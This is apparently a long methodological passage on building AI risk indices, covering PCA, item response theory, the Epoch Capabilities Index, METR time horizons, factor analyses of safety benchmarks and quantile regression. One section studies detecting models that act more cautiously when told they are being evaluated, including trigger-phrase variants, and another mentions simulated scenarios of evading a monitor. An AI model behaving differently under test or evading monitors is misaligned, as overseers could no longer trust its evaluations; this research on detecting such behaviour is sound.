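Huang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.84 between the score and the models' average failure rate in 400 simulated cases. The standard formula for a correlation from 13 independent models gives a 95% interval from about 0.54 to 0.95. Across individual combinations of model and scenario, the correlation was 0.57. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capabilities, but Gemini 3 Pro failed more often and scored higher on evasion, so a capability score alone would not have shown the difference.

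This is better evidence than most safety indices have, but it doesn't establish that multiplication is the right rule for real harm. The researchers built each scenario from one aspect of each factor and counted a failure only when the model both achieved the harmful goal and evaded the monitor, so harm in these scenarios requires several conditions at once, as the formula assumes. The simulations also stand in for real losses of control, which Huang and colleagues say nobody can safely observe.

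### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) takes the weights from the score table itself. It has four steps:

1. **Standardise.** Subtract each test's mean over the models and divide by its standard deviation, so that every column has mean 0 and variance 1. Call the results z₁, …, zₚ.
2. **Correlate.** Compute the correlation between every pair of columns and arrange the results in a p × p matrix R.
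3. **Find the weights.** Among all sets of weights whose squares add up to 1, choose the set w for which the weighted sum varies most across models. This sum has variance wᵀRw. The best weights satisfy Rw = λw for the largest possible λ, which makes w the leading eigenvector of R and λ its eigenvalue.
4. **Score the models.** Each model's index value is w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₚzₚ, the first principal component.

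The eigenvalue λ is the variance of the component. Each of the p standardised scores has variance 1, so the component accounts for a share λ/p of the total variance.

Suppose that three scores all have correlations of 0.6 with one another:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Test 2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Test 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |

Multiplying this matrix by (1, 1, 1) gives (2.2, 2.2, 2.2), so equal weights satisfy the equation with λ = 2.2. The other two eigenvalues are 0.4. The first component accounts for 2.2/3, or 73%, of the variance, and each weight is 1/√3 = 0.577. A model that is 1 standard deviation above average on the first test, 0.5 above on the second and 0.2 below on the third has an index value of 0.577 × 1.3 = 0.75. The sign of the weights is arbitrary, because −w gives an index with the same variance as w, so the analyst has to decide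 which direction means "riskier".

The first component is the single number from which a linear formula can reconstruct the standardised scores with the smallest total squared error. When all the correlations are equal, as here, this component ranks models exactly as the mean of the standardised scores does. The two methods differ when some tests correlate more strongly than others.

If the analyst adds a fourth test that is uncorrelated with the first three, PCA gives it zero weight, whereas a plain average gives it a quarter of the weight. Zero weight is an advantage if the fourth test is pure noise, but if it is the only test of a rare danger, PCA leaves that danger out of the index.

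Adding a test that largely repeats an existing one has the opposite effect. Suppose that the table contains several versions of Test 1, which correlate at 0.95 with each other and at 0.6 with Tests 2 and 3. The index then changes as follows:

| Versions of Test 1 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of total weight on Test 1 and its copies | 33% | 65% | 88% |
| Share of total weight on Test 2 | 33% | 17% | 6% |
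| Correlation of index with Test 1 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Correlation of index with Test 2 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Variance in the first component | 73% | 77% | 86% |

With three versions of Test 1 in the table, a plain average of the five columns would give them 60% of the weight, and PCA gives them 65%. The first component's share of the variance also rises, so an analyst who took that share as a sign of quality would think the index had improved, although the table only repeats the same information more times. AI testing is prone to this problem because writing another multiple-choice test takes less work than designing a test of a new danger.

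Standardisation measures each model relative to the others in the table, so adding or removing one model can change the index values of all the others. It also gives small differences on a saturated test as much weight as large differences on a hard one. If those small differences are random, PCA reduces their weight because they don't correlate with scores on other tests, but a plain average of standardised scores does not.

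PCA produces a strong first component when applied to capability tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes an analysis by Greg Burnham in which two components explained most of the variance. The first was roughly general capability. Burnham called the second "Claudiness", a combination of strong coding with weaker vision and mathematics that is common in Anthropic's Claude models. These results don't show whether safety scores have a similarly simple structure, or what their common factor measures.

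### Item response theory and missing scores

Ordinary PCA needs a complete table of scores, and real tables are mostly empty. The table Ho and colleagues used has 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. This fills only 19% of the 6,802 possible entries, even after they removed every model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. Keeping only models with a score on every benchmark would leave few or none. Filling the gaps with each benchmark's average would pull strong models down and weak ones up.

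Item response theory avoids both problems by modelling how each score arises. Its two-parameter form is the S-shaped curve that Romero-Alvarado and colleagues use for capabilities,

P = σ(a(θ − b)),

where the steepness a is called the item's discrimination, because it determines how sharply the item separates strong test-takers from weak ones. If θ = 2, b = 1 and a = 1.5, then P = σ(1.5) = 0.82. A model with θ = 1 would succeed half the time, and one with θ = 0 would succeed 18% of the time.

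The abilities, difficulties and discriminations are all unknown at first, so a computer searches for the values that together make the observed answers most probable. The calculation uses only the items each model attempted, so the analyst does not have to fill in missing answers.

Suppose that two tests both have a discrimination of 1, and that three models took them as follows:

| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Ability |
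|---|---|---|---|
| X | 73% | not taken | 1.0 |
| Y | not taken | 62% | 2.5 |
| Z | 88% | 50% | 2.0 |

Inverting the curve gives ability minus difficulty as ln(P/(1 − P)). For Model Z this is 2.0 on the easy test and 0 on the hard one, so the hard test is 2.0 units harder. If we set the easy test's difficulty at 0, Model X's 73% on the easy test implies an ability of 1.0, and Model Y's 62% on the hard test implies 2.0 + 0.5 = 2.5. Model Y is therefore more capable than Model X, although its percentage is lower.

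The comparison works only because Model Z took both tests. If no chain of shared tests connected Model X to Model Y, their abilities would be on unrelated scales. Because Model Z is the only link, any error in its scores affects the comparison between Models X and Y.

The method also assumes that the missing scores would have followed the same curves. That assumption could fail if developers publish only their good results, or if testers give a dangerous-capability test only to models they already suspect of having the capability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, acknowledges that developers may select flattering results, and tries to reduce this bias by running its own tests and collecting scores from independent leaderboards.

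### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known application of this approach to AI models is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which grew out of the work by Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. It places models and benchmarks on one scale:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)),

where C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b and α_b is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Ho and colleagues chose the values that minimised the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty to keep the estimates from becoming extreme. Unlike standard item response theory, the method uses each model's overall score on a benchmark instead of its answers to single questions, because many developers never publish the answers.

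Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* explains that the index rescales scores before combining them, so that random guessing counts as 0% and the highest attainable score counts as 100%. On a four-option test, a raw score of 70% becomes (0.70 − 0.25)/0.75 = 60%. The first version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had errors in 43% of those in its main tiers, so the highest attainable score there was 57%, which becomes 100%.

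If testers have run a model with several settings, such as different amounts of thinking time, the index uses its best score on each benchmark. This is reasonable for a measure of what a model can do, because poor elicitation hides ability. But it favours models that testers have run more often, since the best of many noisy scores tends to be too high. The best scores may also come from different settings on different benchmarks, so the index can describe a combination of results that no single setting would produce. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, an independent reconstruction, instead treats each level of thinking effort as a separate model. Its values differ from Epoch's partly for this reason and partly because it uses other benchmarks and adds human baselines.

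Epoch sets the scale's units by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, because the formula alone does not determine them. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does multiplying every capability and difficulty by a constant and dividing the slopes by that constant. A value of 0 has no special meaning, and the scale has no maximum. A ten-point difference is supposed to represent the same gain in capability anywhere on the scale.

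A benchmark measures a model's capability more precisely at some scores than at others. *A benchmark is a sensor* compares a benchmark to a measuring instrument whose margin of error varies along its range. On the S-curve with a slope of 1, an error of 5 percentage points shifts the capability estimate by about 0.2 units when the model scores 50%, but by about 1.05 units when it scores 95%. Scores near 0 or 100% also vary less, so using the same 5-point error at both scores exaggerates the difference. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the current version of the ECI assumes that the standard deviation of a score is proportional to √(μ(1 − μ)), where μ is the expected score. An error of 5 points at 50% then corresponds to 2.2 points at 95%, which shifts the capability estimate by about 0.46 units, still more than twice the shift at 50%.

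Epoch AI publishes a margin of error for each model's index value. *ECI frontier trend* gives OpenAI's o1 a value of 142.7 (90% interval 140.9 to 143.7) and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a value of 144.6 (142.6 to 147.3). The intervals overlap, so the data do not clearly separate the two models. The highest value has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so over longer periods the increase is much larger than the margin of error.

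### What the ECI leaves out

Ho and colleagues say that one number cannot fully describe a model's capabilities. The index explains 71% of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. The remaining differences form a pattern. Some Claude models do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Google's Gemini models do the opposite. Epoch warns that a highly specialised model can have a low ECI even if it is very capable in its own field. This is a serious gap for safety, since a model might be dangerous because of one exceptional skill.

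The ECI also has the near-copy problem. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence, and they consider their collection of benchmarks biased towards mathematics and reasoning. The method probably also overestimates the difficulty of new benchmarks on which hardly any model has scored well, because almost all the data lie on the flat lower part of the benchmark's curve.

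Developers can also train for the benchmarks, which makes their models look more capable than they are on other tasks. Epoch sees some evidence that developers of openly downloadable models do this more aggressively. Because Epoch refits the whole index when new results arrive, a model's value can change slightly even if its own scores have not. A regulator who used a fixed index value as a warning threshold would have to check after each update whether it still represented the same level of capability.

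The ECI is still useful for comparing models. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) used it to measure how outdated the models in academic studies are. The median paper tested models 10.45 points below the best one available at the time of testing. Among the 746 papers that stated when they ran their tests and had a usable score, the median gap was 3.52 points. The ECI suits this kind of comparison because the task requires only the difference in general capability between two models.

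Using the ECI as an alarm is harder. Ho and colleagues simulated data in which AI progress suddenly doubled in speed, and their method usually detected the change within two to three months. But when they simulated steady progress, the method falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. They recommend treating such a signal as a reason to investigate. Even this was an easier problem than predicting harm, because the method only had to detect a change in what the benchmarks measure.

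Epoch also produces versions of the ECI for single fields. Its 2026 analysis *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can turn a software weakness into a working attack. Epoch concluded that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was a major advance in this skill. A cyber index is closer to a specific harm than the general ECI, but it still measures only capability.

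### Tying ability to a unit people understand

An ECI of 150 means little to someone who doesn't know how GPT-5 performs. METR, a research non-profit, uses a more familiar unit, time. An AI model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, where length is how long a human professional needs for the task. GPT-4's time horizon is about 4 minutes.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, show that the time horizon is also a form of item response theory. METR has 228 software tasks and an estimate of the human time t for each. For most tasks it comes from professionals who completed them against the clock, and for the other 29% from an expert's judgement. METR's original method assumes that model j succeeds with probability p, where

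ln(p/(1 − p)) = α_j − β_j log₂(t).

At p = 0.5 the left-hand side is zero, so the time horizon is t = 2^(α_j/β_j). For example, a model with α = 4 and β = 2 has a time horizon of 2² = 4 minutes. On a 16-minute task, its log-odds of success are 4 − 2 × 4 = −4, a success rate of about 2%.

The time horizon differs from the ECI mainly in how it measures a task's difficulty. The ECI infers difficulty from how AI models perform, so it can combine benchmarks on many subjects. The time horizon uses how long the task takes humans, which gives its values a meaning outside the data but limits it to tasks for which somebody has measured or estimated that time. METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, and a long time horizon on them may not carry over to other work.

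Capability scores and time horizons agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues fitted a line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon, using about 60% of the models that had both measures, and tested it on the rest. The fit had an R² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. On their original scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, which correspond on the line to time horizons of about 4 minutes and 3 hours. This agreement supports the ECI as a measure of capability but provides no evidence about harm, because both measures record success at tasks.

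Equal steps on a scale can differ in difficulty even when the scale uses a familiar unit such as time. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line relating task difficulty to log₂(t), where t is the time a task takes people, with a flexible curve. The curve was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, meaning that within this range, tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for AI models. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

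## What the common factor in safety scores measures

An index computed only from evaluation scores can warn of severe harm only if the pattern it extracts from the score table has something to do with harm. The argument for expecting this has three steps:

1. Safety scores share one main latent factor.
2. This factor is dangerousness, a model's tendency to cause tail harm at a given level of exposure and safeguards.
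3. An index that estimates the factor therefore tracks danger.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. An analyst can check the number of factors from the score table alone, but finding out what a factor measures requires outside information, such as the models' sizes, their release dates or the harm they caused.

### One strong factor in capability scores

The idea of a general factor comes from research on human intelligence. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a single quantity, general intelligence, explained the pattern. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the first principal component of human test scores typically accounts for 40% to 60% of their variance.

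AI models' capability scores have a similar structure. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) reports a single general factor in the results of 156 models on ten benchmarks. Krakauer analysed the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks covering general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first principal component accounted for 90% of the variance and weighted all five benchmarks almost equally.

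The "fall" in Krakauer's title refers to what happened when he grouped models by release date and analysed each group separately, using four of the benchmarks:

| Release period | Models | Variance in first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 64% |

His explanation is that developers at first improved their models mainly by making them larger, which raised all the scores together. From late 2024 they also released reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models gained more on hard mathematics than on recall of facts, so the scores no longer rose together.

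The last row is weak evidence for this because it covers only four models. Random scores for four models on four tests would typically produce a first component with about 60% of the variance, close to the 64% observed. Krakauer cautions that he cannot confirm a second factor statistically. When he pooled all 22 models, the first component's share stayed above 90% throughout, although it fell from a peak of 95.5% to 93.3% as he added the newest models.

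The pooled figure has a different weakness, because early models score low across the benchmarks and later models score high. Release date alone explained 47% to 72% of the variance in each of the five benchmarks. When Krakauer removed this trend and repeated the analysis, comparing each model with others of its time, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. The trend over time therefore accounts for some of the general factor, but not most of it.

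Krakauer also looked for specialisation by removing the first component and correlating the remainders. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24. This is mostly arithmetic, because when five tests have equal weights in a component, each model's remainders add up to zero and their average correlation has to be about −0.25. But competition mathematics and graduate-level science still correlated at +0.59, and school mathematics and programming at +0.53, which suggests that each pair shares something beyond general capability.

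Even a dominant factor need not correspond to any single property of the models. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that tests can correlate because they draw on overlapping sets of abilities. Suppose reading, arithmetic and planning are unrelated skills, and one test depends equally on reading and arithmetic, another on arithmetic and planning, and a third on planning and reading. Each pair of tests shares one skill, so every correlation is 0.5. The first principal component then accounts for 67% of the variance, even though no skill affects all three tests.

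### Several factors in safety scores

Safety scores fit the one-factor premise much less well. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, by two independent researchers and two from the UK AI Security Institute, covers 192 models and eight benchmarks with more than 5,000 items. For the factor analysis, the researchers used the 134 models with a valid grade on every item. They estimated each model's ability on each benchmark, then examined how many factors were needed to reproduce the correlations between the eight sets of estimates.

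A single factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted badly. Its RMSEA, a measure of the mismatch between predicted and actual correlations, was 0.32, when values below 0.06 conventionally count as a close fit. Two factors explained 69% and three explained 77%. The researchers named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. The benchmarks divide among them as follows:

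| Benchmark | What it rewards | Grader | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | refusing harmful requests | language model | refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | refusing harmful requests | language model | refusal strictness |
| AHB | refusing harmful requests | language model | refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | answering harmless requests that look harmful | language model | refusal strictness (reversed) |
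| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | text-similarity program | truthfulness |
| Do-Not-Answer | refusing harmful requests | classifier | truthfulness |
| AdvBench | refusing harmful requests | search for set phrases | contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | handling borderline health requests | search for set phrases | contextual harm |

Refusal strictness is almost uncorrelated with truthfulness (0.01) but has a correlation of 0.65 with contextual harm.

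The evidence that one factor is too few is stronger than the evidence that there are exactly three. Some statistical criteria favour three factors and others two, and the RMSEA never indicates a close fit. An analysis of individual items, which skips the step of estimating one ability per benchmark, also clearly rejected a single factor but did not settle whether there are two or three. The researchers treat "at least two" as the firm conclusion. This agrees with Stewart and colleagues' finding that separate abilities for different kinds of request predicted the answers in HELM Safety better than a single ability did.

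The names of the factors are also uncertain. The researchers describe the factors as summaries of which benchmarks go together, not necessarily as validated traits. In the table, each type of grader appears in only one group. All four benchmarks graded by language models belong to refusal strictness, and the two graded by a search for set phrases make up contextual harm. Do-Not-Answer and AdvBench both test refusal of harmful requests, yet neither is grouped with HarmBench. The grouping may reflect real differences in behaviour, since the items differ too, but errors shared by graders of the same type could also explain part of it. Regrading all eight benchmarks with the same judge would help separate the two explanations.

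### What an average of these scores hides

OR-Bench-Hard correlates at between −0.67 and −0.77 with HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. Consider three imaginary models, with scores from 0 to 1 where higher is better:

| Model | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench | OR-Bench-Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
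| Strict | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| Discerning | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

The strict and the discerning model have the same average, although they would behave very differently in use. A program that refuses everything scores higher than both, because two of the three tests reward refusal and only one penalises it. With two over-refusal tests and one test of harmful requests, a program that answers everything would have the advantage, so the ranking depends on how many tests of each kind the table contains.

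Averaging opposed scores also makes the result harder to reproduce from a small set of items. The researchers tried to recover the models' ranking on various averages from 25 well-chosen items. For the plain average of HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, the recovered ranking correlated at 0.79 with the full one. When they reversed the OR-Bench-Hard scores so that a high score on any of the three meant more refusal, the correlation rose to 0.96.

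PCA makes this reversal automatically, because it can give a test a negative weight. In the one-factor version of the item-level analysis, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench had loadings (strengths of association with the factor) of +0.92 and +0.90, and OR-Bench-Hard had −0.64. The main factor in these scores is therefore close to strictness. An index of strictness might help predict misuse, since a model that refuses nearly everything gives attackers little help, and its refusals of harmless requests are only a nuisance. But the index fails if attackers can easily get around the refusals, and it has no obvious connection with loss of control, in which the model takes a harmful action that nobody asked for.

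### Catching models that change their behaviour under test

A common factor could also arise because some models recognise tests and behave more cautiously in them. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* includes a check for this based on the pattern of a model's answers. Given the difficulty of each item, a model's overall ability implies which items it should pass. A model that fails easy items while passing hard ones has an improbable pattern, even if its total score looks normal. Psychologists use the same method, called person-fit, to detect cheating and careless answers.

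To test the alarm, the researchers gave models a prompt saying that they were under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible. The instruction applied to every item in some runs, and in others only to the type of harm on which the model was weakest or only when a trigger phrase appeared. The alarm was set to go off for 10% of ordinary models. It flagged 90% of the runs that targeted the weakest area and 97% of those with a trigger phrase, but only 35% of those with caution on every item. Each detection rate comes from about 30 runs.

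The check is weakest when a model is cautious on every item, which also damages an index the most. Such caution raised the estimated ability by a median of 1.69 units, which would lift a model's chance of passing an item of average steepness (a discrimination of 1) from 50% to 84%. The selective prompts raised ability by only 0.24 to 0.35 units, which would lift the same chance to between 56% and 59%.

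Comparing each run with an earlier estimate of the same model's ability caught 84% of the runs with caution throughout, and the two checks together caught 94% to 97% of each kind of run. This comparison requires a trustworthy earlier measurement, which a newly released model doesn't have. The researchers also acknowledge that a model that had learned during training to hide its behaviour might be harder to catch than one following a prompt.

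### Capability in safety scores

The common factor in safety scores could simply be general capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Safetywashing* for a wide range of safety benchmarks. Safetywashing means presenting a gain in capability as progress in safety, which is easy if more capable models score higher on a safety benchmark.

Their method has three steps. They ran PCA on the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and used the first principal component, which held about 71% of the variance, as each model's capability score. They then oriented every safety benchmark so that higher meant safer. Finally, they computed the rank correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark. Some of the results were:

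| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | recognises moral considerations | +0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | avoids common misconceptions | +0.81 |
| MT-Bench | gives responses that people prefer | +0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | treats social groups equally | +0.33 |
| Human jailbreaks | resists jailbreaks written by people | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | behaves ethically in text adventures | −0.50 |
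| Sycophancy test | doesn't simply repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another, so ETHICS, TruthfulQA and MT-Bench were at least as strongly correlated with general capability as capability benchmarks typically were with each other. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined mostly reflect capability and the computing power used in training.

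"Safetywashing" tentatively suggests that scores on tests of moral knowledge correlate with capability while scores on tests of propensity do not, but it warns against relying on this distinction without measuring the correlation. Even tests with similar purposes can behave quite differently. For example, two common scores measure calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. The Brier score correlated at 0.955 with accuracy on the same questions, while root-mean-square calibration error correlated at only 0.20. The Brier score includes a term that shrinks as a model becomes more accurate, so a model can improve its score by answering more questions correctly, even if its calibration has not improved.

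Ren and colleagues focused on positive correlations because only these let a developer pass off capability as safety. But a strong negative correlation affects what a common factor measures just as much. The WMDP biology score correlates with capability even more strongly than the ETHICS score does, but negatively. If both are in the same table, PCA will give them weights with opposite signs, and the first principal component will largely measure capability. In a plain average, capability will partly cancel out, by an amount that depends on which tests are in the table.

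The weaker correlations are imprecise. With 26 models, a correlation of −0.31 has a 95% interval from roughly −0.6 to +0.1, and the true uncertainty is probably larger because many of the models are related. The study dates from 2024 and used models such as Llama 3, before there were reasoning models. If Krakauer is right that reasoning models weaken the general factor, the capability score the study used for comparison would now capture less of what models can do.

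Later work also gives clearer evidence that safety scores measure more than capability. In the audit by Wang and colleagues, AgentHarm safety and the jailbreak test still agreed after adjustment for general knowledge, so the two tests share something besides general knowledge. If TruthfulQA still mainly reflects capability, the study of 192 models also supports this, because its truthfulness factor is unrelated to refusal strictness. But all eight benchmarks in that study are safety benchmarks, so its factor analysis does not show which of the three factors, if any, is capability.

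### How much of the factor is model size

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in benchmark scores is largely a proxy for model size, measured by the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training). He used the results of 4,395 openly available models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning and language problems. In a standard factor analysis with five factors, one accounted for 72% of the variance that the five explained together. The logarithm of model size explained 47% of the variance in models' scores on this factor.

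In the standard analysis, a model's scores are x = Lf + e, where f is its list of capabilities, L contains the loadings that link each capability to each task, and e is error specific to each task. Kearns calls his alternative the structured capabilities model. It adds an equation for the capabilities themselves:

f = w log(n) + r,

where n is the number of parameters, w is the effect of size on each capability, and r is the remainder that size does not predict. Suppose that w is 0.5 for some capability. A model with 70 billion parameters has a natural logarithm of size 2.3 higher than one with 7 billion, so size alone predicts that it will be 1.15 units more capable. If the estimated gap is only 0.9, the larger model is weaker than its size would suggest.

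Kearns also transforms each score x before the analysis, using ln((x − c)/(1 − x)), where c is the score expected from guessing. On a task with two options, c is 0.5, so a score of 0.8 becomes 0.41 and a score of 0.9 becomes 1.39. A gain near the top of the scale then counts for more than an equal gain in the middle, which matches the S-shaped curve that scores follow as model size increases.

With both changes, two large factors and a smaller one replaced the dominant factor. The large factors accounted for 41% and 36% of the shared variance, and the smaller one for 14%. The smaller factor appeared mainly in the largest AI models, on tasks that require keeping track of several steps. Adding model size also improved the statistical model on two standard criteria that balance fit against complexity.

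The results support a weaker claim than the one Kearns makes. When he applied the transformation without accounting for size, he found nearly the same three factors, with 41%, 37% and 14%. The dominant factor therefore disappeared mostly because of how he rescaled the scores, not because he accounted for size. The three new factors also still rise with size. In a simpler check, he removed the effect of size from each task separately, and the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Size is thus an important part of the general factor, but models of the same size still differ in ways that affect many tasks at once.

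The structured model also predicted scores on tasks left out of the fitting somewhat better than a PCA-based approach, with lower error on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the average improvement was not statistically significant. None of the tasks measures safety, so Kearns does not show what a common factor in safety scores would be. His method could still be useful for studying safety scores. An analyst could include model size, or a capability score such as the ECI where size is secret, and see what the safety scores still have in common.

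### If capability is itself dangerous

General capability may itself cause tail harm, so it may be a mistake to exclude it from an index of danger as a nuisance factor, as the discussion so far has suggested. A model that cannot plan a cyberattack or help design a pathogen can do little damage of that kind, whatever its propensities. Ren and colleagues found that more capable models knew more about subjects relevant to weapons, with correlations of 0.88 for biology, 0.81 for chemistry and 0.86 for cybersecurity. They conclude that AI doesn't necessarily become safer as it becomes more capable, even though many safety scores improve.

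If capability drives severe harm, an index dominated by capability could predict that harm well, provided the analyst treats higher capability as higher risk. An average of scores such as ETHICS and TruthfulQA would do the opposite, because it would rise with capability and rank the most capable models as the safest. PCA does not fix the sign of the component, so the scores alone cannot show whether a high value means more danger or less.

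WMDP measures knowledge, however, and knowledge is only one ingredient of harm. How well capability predicts danger also depends on how it relates to propensity. Suppose that danger is the sum of capability and a propensity to cause harm, each with variance 1, and that the two have a correlation of ρ. The correlation between capability and danger is then

√((1 + ρ)/2).

If the two are unrelated, this is 0.71, and a pure capability index predicts danger fairly well. If developers train their more capable models to behave better, so that ρ is −0.5, it falls to 0.50, and at ρ = −0.9 it is 0.22. Capability would contribute just as much to danger in all three cases, but it would predict which models are dangerous much less well as ρ became more negative. The index also couldn't show which of several equally capable models was more dangerous.

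Deciding between these possibilities requires data on harm. The most direct test would compare how well three sets of predictors forecast severe harm out of sample: a capability index alone, the safety scores with capability removed, and both together. If adding capability to the safety scores does not improve the forecast, capability is a nuisance factor. If capability alone forecasts harm as well as both together, a separate safety index is unnecessary, because the ECI already measures capability.

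Such a comparison would have to account for how widely each model is used and when it was released. More capable models tend to attract more users, so they could cause more recorded harm even if each use were no more dangerous. Capability and AI use have also grown over time, and any two quantities that grow over time will correlate. Comparing models released in the same few months would remove most of this trend. Comparing larger and smaller versions of one model would also help, because these usually share much of their training and many of their safeguards but differ in capability.

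The comparison should also examine the worst periods, not just average harm. If capability mainly limits how much damage a model can do when something goes wrong, it may have little effect in ordinary periods and a large effect in the worst ones. Averaging across periods could then make capability look irrelevant.

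## Quantile regression as a test of tail prediction

A regression on average harm can overlook an index that predicts disasters. Suppose an analyst sorts models into two groups by their index values and records the harm each group causes in ten periods, in millions of dollars:

| Group | Harm in ten periods | Mean | Median | 0.9 quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low index | 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
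| High index | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 5, 10 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Ordinary regression predicts the mean, which is $2 million in both groups, so it finds no relation between the index and harm. But harm exceeds $3 million only in the high-index group. Compared with the low-index group, that group has a median $1 million lower and a 0.9 quantile $2 million higher.

A simple formula shows how this happens. Let x be the index and let harm be

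y = a + bx + (1 + cx)e,

where e is random with mean zero and does not depend on x, and 1 + cx is positive. The mean of y is a + bx, so a regression on the mean estimates b. If q(τ) is the τ quantile of e, the τ quantile of harm is a + bx + (1 + cx)q(τ), which has a slope of b + cq(τ). When b is zero, the mean does not change with the index, but the upper quantiles rise with it if c is positive.

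Equal means are a contrived case, since a longer tail usually raises the mean too. But a regression for the mean estimates that increase imprecisely, because a few very large outcomes dominate the estimate.

### The quantile loss

A regression needs a rule for scoring its errors. Ordinary regression squares them, which makes the mean the best forecast. Quantile regression uses a different penalty. If y is the outcome, q the forecast and u = y − q the error, the quantile loss is

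ρ(u) = τu if u is zero or positive, and (τ − 1)u if u is negative.

The loss is never negative, because (τ − 1) and u are both negative in the second case. At τ = 0.9, the loss is 0.9 for a forecast that is $1 million too low and 0.1 for one $1 million too high. Underestimating harm therefore produces nine times the loss of overestimating it by the same amount, so the best forecast is a high one.

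To see that the best forecast is the τ quantile, raise q by a small amount d. Each outcome below q now costs (1 − τ)d more, and each outcome above q costs τd less. If a share F of outcomes lies below q, the average loss changes by

(1 − τ)dF − τd(1 − F) = d(F − τ).

Raising the forecast reduces the loss while F, the share of outcomes below the forecast, is less than τ, and increases the loss once F is greater than τ. The loss is therefore lowest when F equals τ.

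Take ten periods with harms of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 40. At τ = 0.9, the total loss for several forecasts is:

| Forecast | Loss from higher outcomes | Loss from lower outcomes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 35.1 | 1.7 | 36.8 |
| 5 | 31.5 | 3.3 | 34.8 |
| 20 | 18.0 | 16.8 | 34.8 |
| 40 | 0 | 34.8 | 34.8 |
| 50 | 0 | 44.8 | 44.8 |

The loss is 34.8 for any forecast from 5 to 40, because raising the forecast by 1 within that range adds 0.1 for each of the nine lower outcomes and subtracts 0.9 for the single higher one. The ten observations therefore do not determine a unique 0.9 quantile. The usual convention picks the smallest value, 5, but 40 fits the data equally well.

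If the worst harm had been 4,000 instead of 40, the quantile under this convention would still be 5, while the mean would rise from 5.2 to 401.2. A quantile is less sensitive than the mean to a single freak outcome, but it also doesn't measure how bad the worst outcomes are.

### From one number to a line

Bassett and Koenker (1978), in *Regression Quantiles*, extended this minimisation from a single number to a linear model. With one index, the model is

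Q(τ | x) = β₀(τ) + β₁(τ)x,

and a computer finds the two coefficients that minimise the total quantile loss over the observations. At τ = 0.5, errors in both directions cost the same, and the line estimates the median. Each quantile has its own coefficients. If β₁(0.5) = 0 and β₁(0.9) = 4, a one-unit rise in the index leaves median harm unchanged and raises the 0.9 quantile by $4 million.

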